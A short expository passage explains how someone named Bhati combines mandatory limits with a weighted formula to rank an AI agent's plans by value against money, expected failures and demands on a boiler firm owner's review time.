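Bhati uses weights in another limited role. Mandatory limits first rule out some plans, and a formula then ranks the rest by taking each plan's value and subtracting weighted amounts for money spent, expected failures and human attention. If the boiler firm gave the owner's time too little weight, its agent might choose a plan that needed 12 reviews when another needed three. But if the hour a day were a mandatory limit, the agent still couldn't choose the plan that needed 40.
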